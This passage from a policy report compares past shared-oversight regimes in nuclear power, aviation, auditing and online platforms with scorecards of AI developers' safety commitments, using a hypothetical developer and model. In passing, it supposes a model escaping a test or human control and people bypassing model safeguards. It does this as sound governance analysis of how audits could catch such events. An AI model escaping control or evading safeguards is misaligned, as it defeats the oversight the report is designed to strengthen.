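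The study has two important limits when applied to AI. Its sample consisted of single-plant firms, according to Harvard's summary, and these are much easier to inspect than a global company. The researchers also did not know why the inspections worked. Toffel told the Daily Herald that the team wanted more data on how inspections reduce injuries and which companies benefit most. An inspector might have pointed out a hazard the owner had missed, or the owner might have feared a fine. A regulator who wanted to copy the result would need to know which, because it would need skilled inspectors in the first case and penalties in the second.

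### Private auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as a developer would under California's SB 813. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether different incentives would make the auditors more honest.

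The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system, and the others received a new one with three main changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
2. The auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, so a plant could not punish an auditor for a bad result.
3. Other engineers went back to some of the plants and repeated the measurements, so an auditor who invented a reading risked exposure.

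In the second year, the auditors in the new system could also earn more by reporting accurately.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants emitted more particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, than the law allowed. Using independent measurements, Duflo and colleagues found that the true share was 59%. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the legal limit. There is no reason for real emissions to cluster there, so the pattern suggests that auditors chose numbers that would keep their customers out of trouble.

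The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants responded by reducing their pollution modestly, by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations.

Because the experiment introduced all parts of the new system together, it cannot show which part had the most effect. Random assignment might achieve little if auditors did not expect anyone to repeat their measurements, and the same might be true of repeat checks if honest auditors lost their customers.

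The state's pollution control board also cooperated with the experiment. It approved the changes and was part of the study team, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, from 3ie, a nonprofit that supports evaluations of development programs. If the board had ignored the audits, factories would have had less reason to clean up.

The Gujarat auditors succeeded, while Responsible Care's certifiers made no visible difference. The Gujarat auditors had two advantages: they measured emissions against a legal limit, and they did not depend on the factory for their next job. No study has separated the effects of these advantages, but lawmakers who want useful AI audits would be wise to provide both.

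### Applying these results to AI

The results about incentives probably apply best to AI, since better technical training does not stop an auditor from wanting to be hired again. Payment from a common pool would be fairly easy to copy. Random assignment would be harder, since it requires several firms that can test a frontier model. With only two such firms, a lottery could still stop a developer from choosing its favorite, but both firms might also want other work from that developer.

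Repeating a random sample of tests could help check many of a developer's claims. Suppose Larkfield's safety report on Heron contains 200 test results, ten of them false, and a second team repeats 20 of the tests at random. The team would have about a 66% chance of picking at least one false result. Twenty tests would cost far less than 200, and Larkfield could not predict which tests would be repeated and report only those honestly. This assumes that Larkfield has kept the version of Heron it tested and that the second team can run the tests properly.

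Random inspections could be useful too. An official might visit Larkfield at short notice to check whether its test environment is really cut off from the internet, or whether its engineers ran the tests they had announced. However, the 9% reduction in injuries is no guide to how much such visits would reduce the risk from AI. Factory inspectors can draw on long experience of what injures workers, but an inspector at Larkfield would know much less about which of its practices might lead to a disaster.

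Catastrophes are also too rare for this kind of research. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 304 accidents over 23,780 plant-years (a plant-year is one plant observed for one year), or about one accident every 78 plant-years. If 12 frontier developers had serious accidents at the same rate, there would be one every six or seven years, and researchers would need nearly 2,000 years to collect as much data. Even with 304 accidents, their result was barely statistically significant.

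King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure of performance because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a company. They used emissions instead, which every large plant had to report each year. AI has no equivalent register and no agreed unit for measuring the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon or escape human control. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and frontier AI is one of the clearest examples.

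Researchers could instead study more common events, such as successful attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, late incident reports or failed security checks. These are worth counting but could mislead. Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents without reducing pollution, so a researcher who looked at only accidents or only pollution would have misjudged the program. Similarly, Larkfield could become much better at blocking requests for stolen passwords while the risk that Heron escapes from a test stayed the same.

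Such studies can also take too long. The chemical industry made certification compulsory in 2005, and Li and colleagues published their study of its effect on accidents in 2018. AI regulators cannot wait 13 years to learn whether an audit rule works, but they can make it easier to find out sooner. If a state does not have enough auditors for every developer, it could choose by lottery which to audit first and compare how often a repeat check confirms each group's claims. With a dozen developers, only a very large difference would be detectable. Randomly selecting claims within each company would provide many more observations, but it would measure honesty rather than safety.

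## Case histories of earlier shared regimes

A lottery can show within a year or two whether auditors report honestly, but not what happens to an oversight arrangement after 20 or 40 years, when people have forgotten the disaster that created it. Several industries have divided oversight duties for that long, so their histories offer evidence.

### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted strict government standards, but it also told the industry to police its own standards. In December 1979, two months after the commission reported, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

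The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a US federal agency, licenses nuclear plants, writes binding rules, inspects plants and punishes violations. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has no legal authority. It inspects plants against standards higher than the law requires and relies on utilities to put pressure on each other.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied the institute as a possible model for offshore drilling and described how its inspections worked around 2010. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying a plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two writing up the results. About a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. The institute inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. It had a budget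 of $99 million and matched industry salaries, so it did not have the AI Office's difficulty competing for specialists.

Each site received a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, the institute's president gathered the chief executives of the 26 nuclear utilities in a private room and showed them all the grades. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The utilities' shared insurer could also see the grades and charged lower premiums to plants with better grades. No utility had ever left the institute, and one that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight.

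In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees calls the US nuclear industry's self-regulation after Three Mile Island communitarian regulation. Utilities had largely ignored each other before the accident. Afterward, each utility's future depended on how safely the worst of them ran its plants, because another meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against every nuclear plant in the country.

Pressure from other utilities was not always enough. In December 1984 the institute's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The institute sent more inspectors and increasingly blunt letters, but only the NRC could close the plant, and it did not order a shutdown until 1987. When the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, submitted a restart plan, a panel convened by the institute condemned it, and several executives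 lost their jobs.

*NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, looked for signs that the NRC was leaving inspections to the institute. It found that the NRC still did its own, about 6,000 a year. But in 1982 the agency had cut a separate series of management inspections from ten a year to between three and six, because the institute was doing similar work.

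The public also lost some information. About 12 times in two years, the NRC decided not to publish a safety notice because the institute had already warned the utilities in confidence. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway. The institute argued that publicizing its own reports would make utilities defensive and less candid with inspectors.

Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following three decades. The institute may not deserve all the credit, because the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and a utility loses money whenever a reactor stops. Critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit, have questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

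Having two overseers does not guarantee that a serious danger is caught in time. By 2001, both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had been inspecting American plants for about two decades or more. That fall, NRC inspectors were so worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio that they prepared an emergency order to shut it down. Senior officials held off, partly to protect the plant's finances, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. In February 2002, workers found that corrosion had made a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel.

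The industry has also tried to shrink the state's role. In 2017 it proposed replacing the NRC's engineering inspections with self-assessments, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary*.

AI developers would find the institute hard to copy. Most nuclear utilities served separate regions, so an inspector from another utility could learn little that would hurt the plant's owner. Larkfield would be much more reluctant to show Heron's training methods to a competitor's engineer. AI developers also have no shared insurer that could raise their premiums for a bad grade.

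### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport, near Washington. The plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

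The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting program in May 1975. The FAA recognized that its power to fine pilots and suspend their licenses would discourage people from trusting the program, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run a new system. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

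NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains how the Aviation Safety Reporting System handles a report. Two analysts read it within five working days, and one of them may telephone the sender for more detail. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix the problem. The analysts remove anything that could identify the people involved, return the part of the form with the sender's name to the sender, and destroy the original report. Many of the anonymous accounts then go into a public database.

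In return for a report, the FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend the pilot's license, though it may still record a violation. This protection applies only if:

- the violation was accidental;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within 10 days.

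The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now receives many more:

| Year | Reports (thousands) |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 90.1 |
| 2015 | 92.2 |
| 2016 | 92.0 |
| 2017 | 94.3 |
| 2018 | 99.0 |
| 2019 | 107.9 |
| 2020 | 65.7 |
| 2021 | 85.5 |
| 2022 | 95.5 |
| 2023 | 106.1 |

By April 2026 the total number of reports had passed 2.3 million, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). These figures are a poor measure of how dangerous flying is. Reports fell by 39% in 2020 because fewer planes flew during the pandemic, and in a normal year they may rise only because more people trust the system.

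Immunity is one reason people use the reporting system, but some simply want a hazard fixed. AOPA found that about 42% of reports have nothing to do with broken rules. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather.

NASA does not verify the reports, and it cannot order anyone to act on them. It also admits that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Flying has become safer since 1976, but aircraft, navigation and training have improved too.

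A similar system for AI would have more trouble keeping reporters anonymous. Thousands of pilots fly the same routes in the same types of aircraft, so NASA can hide a pilot's identity by removing a few details. If a Larkfield engineer reported that a model had escaped from an unusual test, competitors and officials might recognize the company immediately, and Larkfield might recognize the engineer. The FAA's promise also protects individuals who make honest mistakes. Immunity for whole companies would be much harder to justify, because a company could use it to avoid punishment for cutting back on safety.

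### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. The Daily Herald reported that Congress expanded the practice to speed up approvals and make American companies more competitive. The FAA once closely supervised the individual employees who acted for it, but it later began delegating to whole organizations and supervising their systems instead. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that safety oversight had eroded since that change.

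Almost 1,500 Boeing employees worked part-time in the unit that acted for the FAA, and Boeing paid their salaries. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the 737 MAX's certification to the company, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) put the figure at 96% in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected its stability in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two, and pilots were largely unaware of it. In two crashes that killed 346 people in total, a faulty sensor made the software push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

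Boeing had evidence of the danger years earlier. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In 2016 one representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensors and repeated activation, but did not report them to the FAA. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure.

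These failures mostly happened within the rules. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA had delegated so much of the work that it no longer knew which questions to ask, and it did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

Delegation was probably not the only cause of the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing was racing to compete with a new Airbus model, and managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own engineers at Boeing's request. In the House report, Democratic staff blamed both Boeing and the FAA, while others have pointed to poor maintenance and pilot training at the airlines. American aviation had also become extremely safe during decades in which manufacturers did some of the FAA's work.

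China, the EU and Canada grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 before the FAA did. This is a good argument for giving more than one regulator the power to act, even if the others rely on one of them for most of the technical work.

An organization can sometimes check itself if it separates the people who do the checking from those who face deadlines. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost a submarine to noncombat causes about once every three years. It then set up a program called SUBSAFE, under which the managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule could choose only from designs that an independent technical authority had approved. A separate safety authority enforced the rules. When the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied the program almost 50 years later, the Navy had lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarines. However, the Navy does not sell submarines,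 so its managers did not have to compete for customers.

In August 2020 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $1.25 million, partly because at least four managers had pressured the FAA's representatives or interfered with their work, according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Facing $1.25M Fine by FAA for Undue Pressure* (2020). The proposed fine equaled about 11 minutes of Boeing's revenue that year. In December 2020 Congress limited how much safety-critical work the FAA can delegate and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

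The problem persisted after the new law passed. In August 2021 the FAA told Boeing that its culture still appeared to discourage the representatives from speaking openly with the agency (Stars and Stripes, 2021). In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled its bolts. That October, Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production was not effective. That failure concerned manufacturing rather than certification, but it suggests that an agency cannot quickly rebuild expertise it has spent years handing over.

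### Accounting firms that reviewed each other

American public companies must hire an outside auditor to check their accounts. Before 2002, the accounting profession mostly policed these auditors itself. Every three years, each firm that audited public companies had another firm review its work. The Public Oversight Board supervised the reviews, but it depended on the profession for funding and could not punish anyone. In 2000, when the board planned special reviews of auditors' independence, the profession's main association refused to pay for them.

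Arthur Andersen passed its last peer review, by its competitor Deloitte, around the time its client Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000.

Nuclear utilities and accounting firms both used peer review, with very different results. A nuclear utility knew that an accident elsewhere could destroy its business, but an accounting firm could hope to win the clients of a disgraced rival. The large accounting firms also reviewed each other, so a firm that was harsh on another could expect the same in return. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had its own inspectors at every plant, whereas no public agency routinely inspected accounting firms.

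In 2002 Congress replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board writes auditing standards, inspects firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. Only two of its five members may be certified accountants. The board is funded by compulsory fees, which accounting firms cannot withhold. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, appoints the members and approves the budget.

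In 2023 the new board's inspectors reported significant shortcomings in 46% of the audits they examined. The figure for all audits is probably lower, because the board chooses many audits that it considers risky. Still, the board seems to be a tougher inspector than the peer reviewers, who had almost never seriously criticized a large firm.

Public oversight has weaknesses of its own. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects US auditors, and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to examine. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its duties to the SEC, but the plan failed in the Senate.

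The Enron case does not prove that peer review caused the scandal, because Enron's executives deceived investors, the accounting rules let them hide debts, and Andersen's other work for Enron gave it a reason to keep them happy. The 2002 law also restricted the services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit and made executives certify their companies' accounts. As in the Gujarat experiment, it is hard to tell which change helped most.

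Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards. California's planned registry of AI auditors will let people report misconduct, but a client is unlikely to report an auditor for a flattering audit. Routine inspections would be a better way to find such audits.

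### Two European codes for online platforms

European officials were slow to accept voluntary codes for technology companies, according to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*. In one early experiment, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission in May 2016 to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and remove it where necessary. Other platforms joined later.

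The companies did the reviewing, and nonprofits tested them. For several weeks in each round, the nonprofits and a few public bodies reported posts they considered illegal and recorded what the platforms did. The Commission then published the results:

| Results published | Reports reviewed within 24 hours | Reported content removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 51% | 59% |
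| January 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |

The early improvement was large, and the tests probably contributed to it, because a company could not simply claim to be doing well. But Germany also passed a law in 2017 that threatened platforms with fines of up to €50 million for failing to deal with illegal content, which gave the companies another reason to hire more reviewers.

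The later decline shows that public scores alone may not sustain an improvement. Some of the decline may reflect changes in which platforms and nonprofits took part. Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter does not explain the decline, because the last tests took place in spring 2022, before he bought the company.

A higher removal rate is not always better, since the nonprofits could be wrong about what was illegal. The tests also did not measure how often platforms removed lawful posts.

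In January 2025 the Commission brought a revised version of the code under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Companies that sign it promise to try to review at least two-thirds of the test reports within 24 hours. This target is lower than the share reviewed within that time in each of the four rounds published from 2018 to 2021.

The EU's disinformation code began in 2018 with weaker checks than its code on illegal hate speech. Platforms mainly reported on their own progress, and critics complained that the code lacked enforcement. Disinformation is also harder to test for than illegal hate speech, because a false post is often legal and people disagree about what is misleading. A stronger version in 2022 added more detailed commitments and reporting.

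Twitter left the EU's code of practice on disinformation in May 2023, and the European Commission could not stop it. The company still had to obey the Digital Services Act, whose main duties for the largest platforms took effect that August. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million under the act for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles for researchers. The fine did not punish X for spreading disinformation or for leaving the code.

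The disinformation code came under the Digital Services Act in July 2025. The largest platforms must now pay for yearly independent audits of the commitments they have signed. Before the change, some companies dropped commitments, including Google, which withdrew from those on fact-checking. Signatories can therefore weaken a voluntary code by dropping commitments before it gains legal force. The same could happen to the EU's AI Code of Practice, since its signatories can also withdraw.

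Nonprofits could adapt the hate-speech tests to some AI risks. They could send Heron the same kinds of dangerous request every six months and publish how often it refused. They would need only an ordinary account and Larkfield's promise not to close it. But these tests could not reveal whether Larkfield had skipped an internal safety test or whether an unreleased model had escaped.

### Comparing a selected sample

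| Case | Who held the main duties | What happened | Condition that probably mattered | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear institute | Other utilities inspected; the NRC set rules and could close plants | Fewer emergency shutdowns, but a near miss at Davis-Besse | Shared risk, insurance costs and a strong regulator | New NRC rules and more experience |
| Aviation reporting | Staff reported; NASA analyzed; the FAA granted immunity | Over 2.3 million reports | A neutral host that kept names secret | Better aircraft and training made flying safer |
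| Boeing's certification | Boeing employees did most checks for the FAA | Two crashes and lasting problems with oversight | The checkers depended on Boeing, and the FAA knew too little | Commercial pressure and poor design |
| Company audits before 2002 | Accounting firms reviewed each other | Andersen passed its review as Enron collapsed | No independent inspector with power to punish | Fraud, weak accounting rules and consulting fees |
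| Hate-speech code | Platforms removed content; nonprofits tested them | Removals rose from 28% to 72%, then fell | Outsiders collected their own evidence | Germany's law and changes in who took part |
| Disinformation code | Platforms reported on themselves | Twitter left, and others later dropped commitments | Companies could leave without a penalty | Disagreement about what counts as disinformation |

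In the more successful cases, outsiders usually had evidence that the company did not control, and someone had the power to act on it. But six cases are too few to show whether these conditions made the difference, because the cases also differed in other ways. Davis-Besse came close to disaster even though it met both conditions.

These six cases are also not a fair sample of shared oversight. People study Boeing and Enron because they failed spectacularly, and few investigators write long reports about delegated checks that worked. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill described one success, the nuclear institute, in detail because it wanted the oil industry to create something similar.

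The same report mentions two less famous failures. In 2004 the SEC began letting large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program, which it ended during the 2008 financial crisis. Electric utilities avoided federal rules on toxic coal ash by adopting their own voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the waste. Including more programs like these in a list of cases would make self-regulation look worse.

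Even a well-documented success can be hard to copy. The commission warned the oil industry not to put its new safety body under the American Petroleum Institute, which had a long record of lobbying against stricter rules. The industry founded its Center for Offshore Safety within the institute in 2011.

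## Studies that score developers against their promises

The nonprofits that tested Europe's hate-speech code could report a post and see whether the platform removed it. AI developers keep or break most of their promises inside their own test environments and security teams, so researchers usually have to score what the companies publish.

### Turning a promise into points

Suppose Larkfield promises to protect Heron's weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who stole them could run a copy of Heron and strip out its safeguards. "Protect" is too vague to score, so researchers split the promise into yes-or-no questions, called indicators, such as whether Larkfield keeps the weights in a secure environment and whether only the staff who need them can get access. The researchers search Larkfield's policies, technical reports and blog posts, award a point for each indicator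 the documents support, and add up the points. Some also send the company questions so it can point out anything they missed.

Yes-or-no scoring avoids arguments about degree, but it can give a developer the same point for a single sentence in a policy as for a security team of fifty people.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, made eight commitments to President Joe Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

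*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies on 30 indicators drawn from these promises, using what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately judged each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The team attributed much of the disagreement, which was high for yes-or-no questions, to the wording of the commitments. For example, the companies had promised to "advance privacy" without saying what would count as doing so.

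The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on keeping such commitments. The guidance may have helped, but most of these companies are also very large and have the resources to write more reports.

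Companies scored best on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92%. This average is somewhat inflated because companies that make no audio or image models automatically received the points for the indicators covering them. Anthropic gained four points this way. Without those indicators, it would have scored 20 out of 26 (77%) instead of 24 out of 30 (80%).

The developers scored worst on their promise to protect model weights, even though it matters a great deal to security. They averaged 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper also reports an average of 23%, because it gives the software company Palantir full marks in one place and zero in another.

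### Why a zero may mean silence

The promise on weights included setting up a "robust insider threat detection program", which would look for employees who might steal the weights. To earn the point, a company had to show that it ran such a program for its models or AI services.

Anthropic got the point because its safety policy indicated that it had an insider risk program. Adobe got a zero, with the explanation "No relevant evidence found." OpenAI, the top scorer overall, also got a zero.

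These scores do not show which company is hardest to steal from. Adobe or OpenAI might have an excellent program but not disclose it, because a description could help a thief avoid it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. The point Anthropic received is uncertain too, because the researchers could not check whether its program would catch anyone.

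Other zeros reflect missing details in what a company published. Adobe told the public that it tested its image generator, Firefly, but not which risks the tests covered, so it got no point for internal testing. Salesforce claimed credit for paying outsiders to report security flaws, but didn't say that the payments covered flaws in its AI systems. If the two companies were already doing what they had promised, each could have earned the point by publishing a few more details.

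### What has happened to the commitments since

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The companies' promises were separate from the order, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody revoked them. But the White House had never set up a way to monitor the promises.

The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The EU and several American states now have such rules for some of these issues, so a company could argue that parts of its 2023 promise have expired, though nobody seems to have settled which parts.

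The September 2026 accord with Trump partly overlaps with the 2023 commitments. Five of its six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, had also signed in 2023. The new accord adds independent auditors, but Wang and colleagues also recommended that companies report publicly on what they have done for each commitment, for instance six months after signing. On that timetable, the six companies would publish their first reports by the end of March 2027.

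### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks they produced

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding set of promises, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strictest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

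Twelve of the 20 companies published a framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, names six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). IBM had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored each criterion from 0% to 100% rather than yes or no, and gave higher scores to firmer and more detailed commitments. A commitment that the company "will" do something scored higher than one that it "may consider" doing it.

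Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI's at 33%. Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, so a company could keep every Seoul commitment and still score poorly.

The detailed results are more useful than the totals. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used terms such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits. The frameworks were also vaguer about stopping than the Seoul promise was. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say.

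A company that matched the highest-scoring competitor on each criterion would have scored 54%. Companies had already written every commitment needed to reach that score, which is a good answer to the argument that AI safety is too new for firmer commitments.

There are two reasons to be careful with the ranking. As Stelling and colleagues disclose, SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. Rankings also depend on which documents researchers read. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks and placed Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind. Another scoreboard, AI Lab Watch, also considered other evidence of safety practices and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

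A company's conduct can also differ from its framework. xAI committed to sharing test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. A draft of its framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August 2025, no longer contained those thresholds.

### Grades from a panel of experts

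The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on more than their promises, using 37 indicators that range from benchmark results to whistleblower policies. The institute's staff gathered evidence until June 3, 2026, and sent each company a survey. Five replied: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, and each decided how to weight the indicators.

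The table compares these grades with the two earlier sets of scores.

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | Index, winter 2025 | Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (as Google) | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | None published | D | D- |
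| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | None published | D- | D- |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | None published | D | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | Not graded | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI score well on all three measures, which is some evidence that the scores are not arbitrary. But all three measures give higher scores to companies that publish a lot, so part of the agreement may only reflect how much each company publishes.

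The experts had to assume that companies' official reports were true. The Future of Life Institute admits that this is a serious limitation and that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor safety. Companies rarely disclose how well they protect their model weights, for instance, so the institute could not assess this.

The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, and some of its indicators reflect that. One records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement organized by the institute, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company could reasonably refuse both and still test its models well. But these are only two of the 37 indicators, and they cannot explain most of the gap between a C+ and an F.

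Readers may take such grades too literally. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues asked 21 people to explore a different set of safety scores (*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, 2026). Twenty said they understood what a score meant, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The group was small and not a random sample, but the result is plausible, because a letter grade is easy to remember and readers may miss the limitations given later in a report.

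### Do companies that sign the EU Code disclose more?

Mistral signed the whole EU Code of Practice and still came last in the Index. One company proves little, but Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, assessed 39 models for use in German public offices. They work for Bundesdruckerei, the company that prints Germany's passports. As part of the assessment, they asked 21 questions about what developers disclose, based largely on the Code's documentation form. Each answer earned up to two points, for a maximum of 42.

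The sample included 18 models from four companies that had signed the Code: Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. These models averaged 27.6 points, while the other 21 averaged 26.3. But two of the signatories' points were for having signed. Without that question, their models would have averaged 25.6, slightly less than the others.

The signatories clearly led in only one area, explaining how customers should and should not use a model, where they scored 63% against the non-signatories' 47%. The non-signatories scored higher on training data (51% to 45%) and on computing power and energy (17% to 6%). The most transparent model, Apertus 70B, came from Swiss AI, which had not signed.

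Dalerci and colleagues attribute this pattern to the kinds of developer in each group. The signatories mostly sell access to their models, so they need rules for customers whether or not they sign a code. Many of the others let anyone download their models for free, and they have to describe how the models work so that people can use them.

The comparison is therefore a weak test of the Code. Several of the models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 2, came out in 2024, before the Code existed, so signing it could only have led their developers to add documents later. The study also covers only public information, while the Code lets developers reserve much of their documentation for the AI Office. A fairer test would compare what the same companies publish about new models before and after they signed.

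### Anthropic drops a promise

In February 2026 Anthropic published the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped a unilateral commitment to pause. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whether or not competitors agreed to do the same. However, in a footnote to the second version, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures.

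Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would carry on and set the pace of development, while the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The argument has some merit, since if Larkfield stopped work on Heron while five competitors continued, it would prevent only the harm that Heron might do.

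But every other developer can make the same argument. If Larkfield and its competitors each promise to pause only when the others do, they can all keep their promises without pausing. Stelling and colleagues had warned in 2025 that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry.

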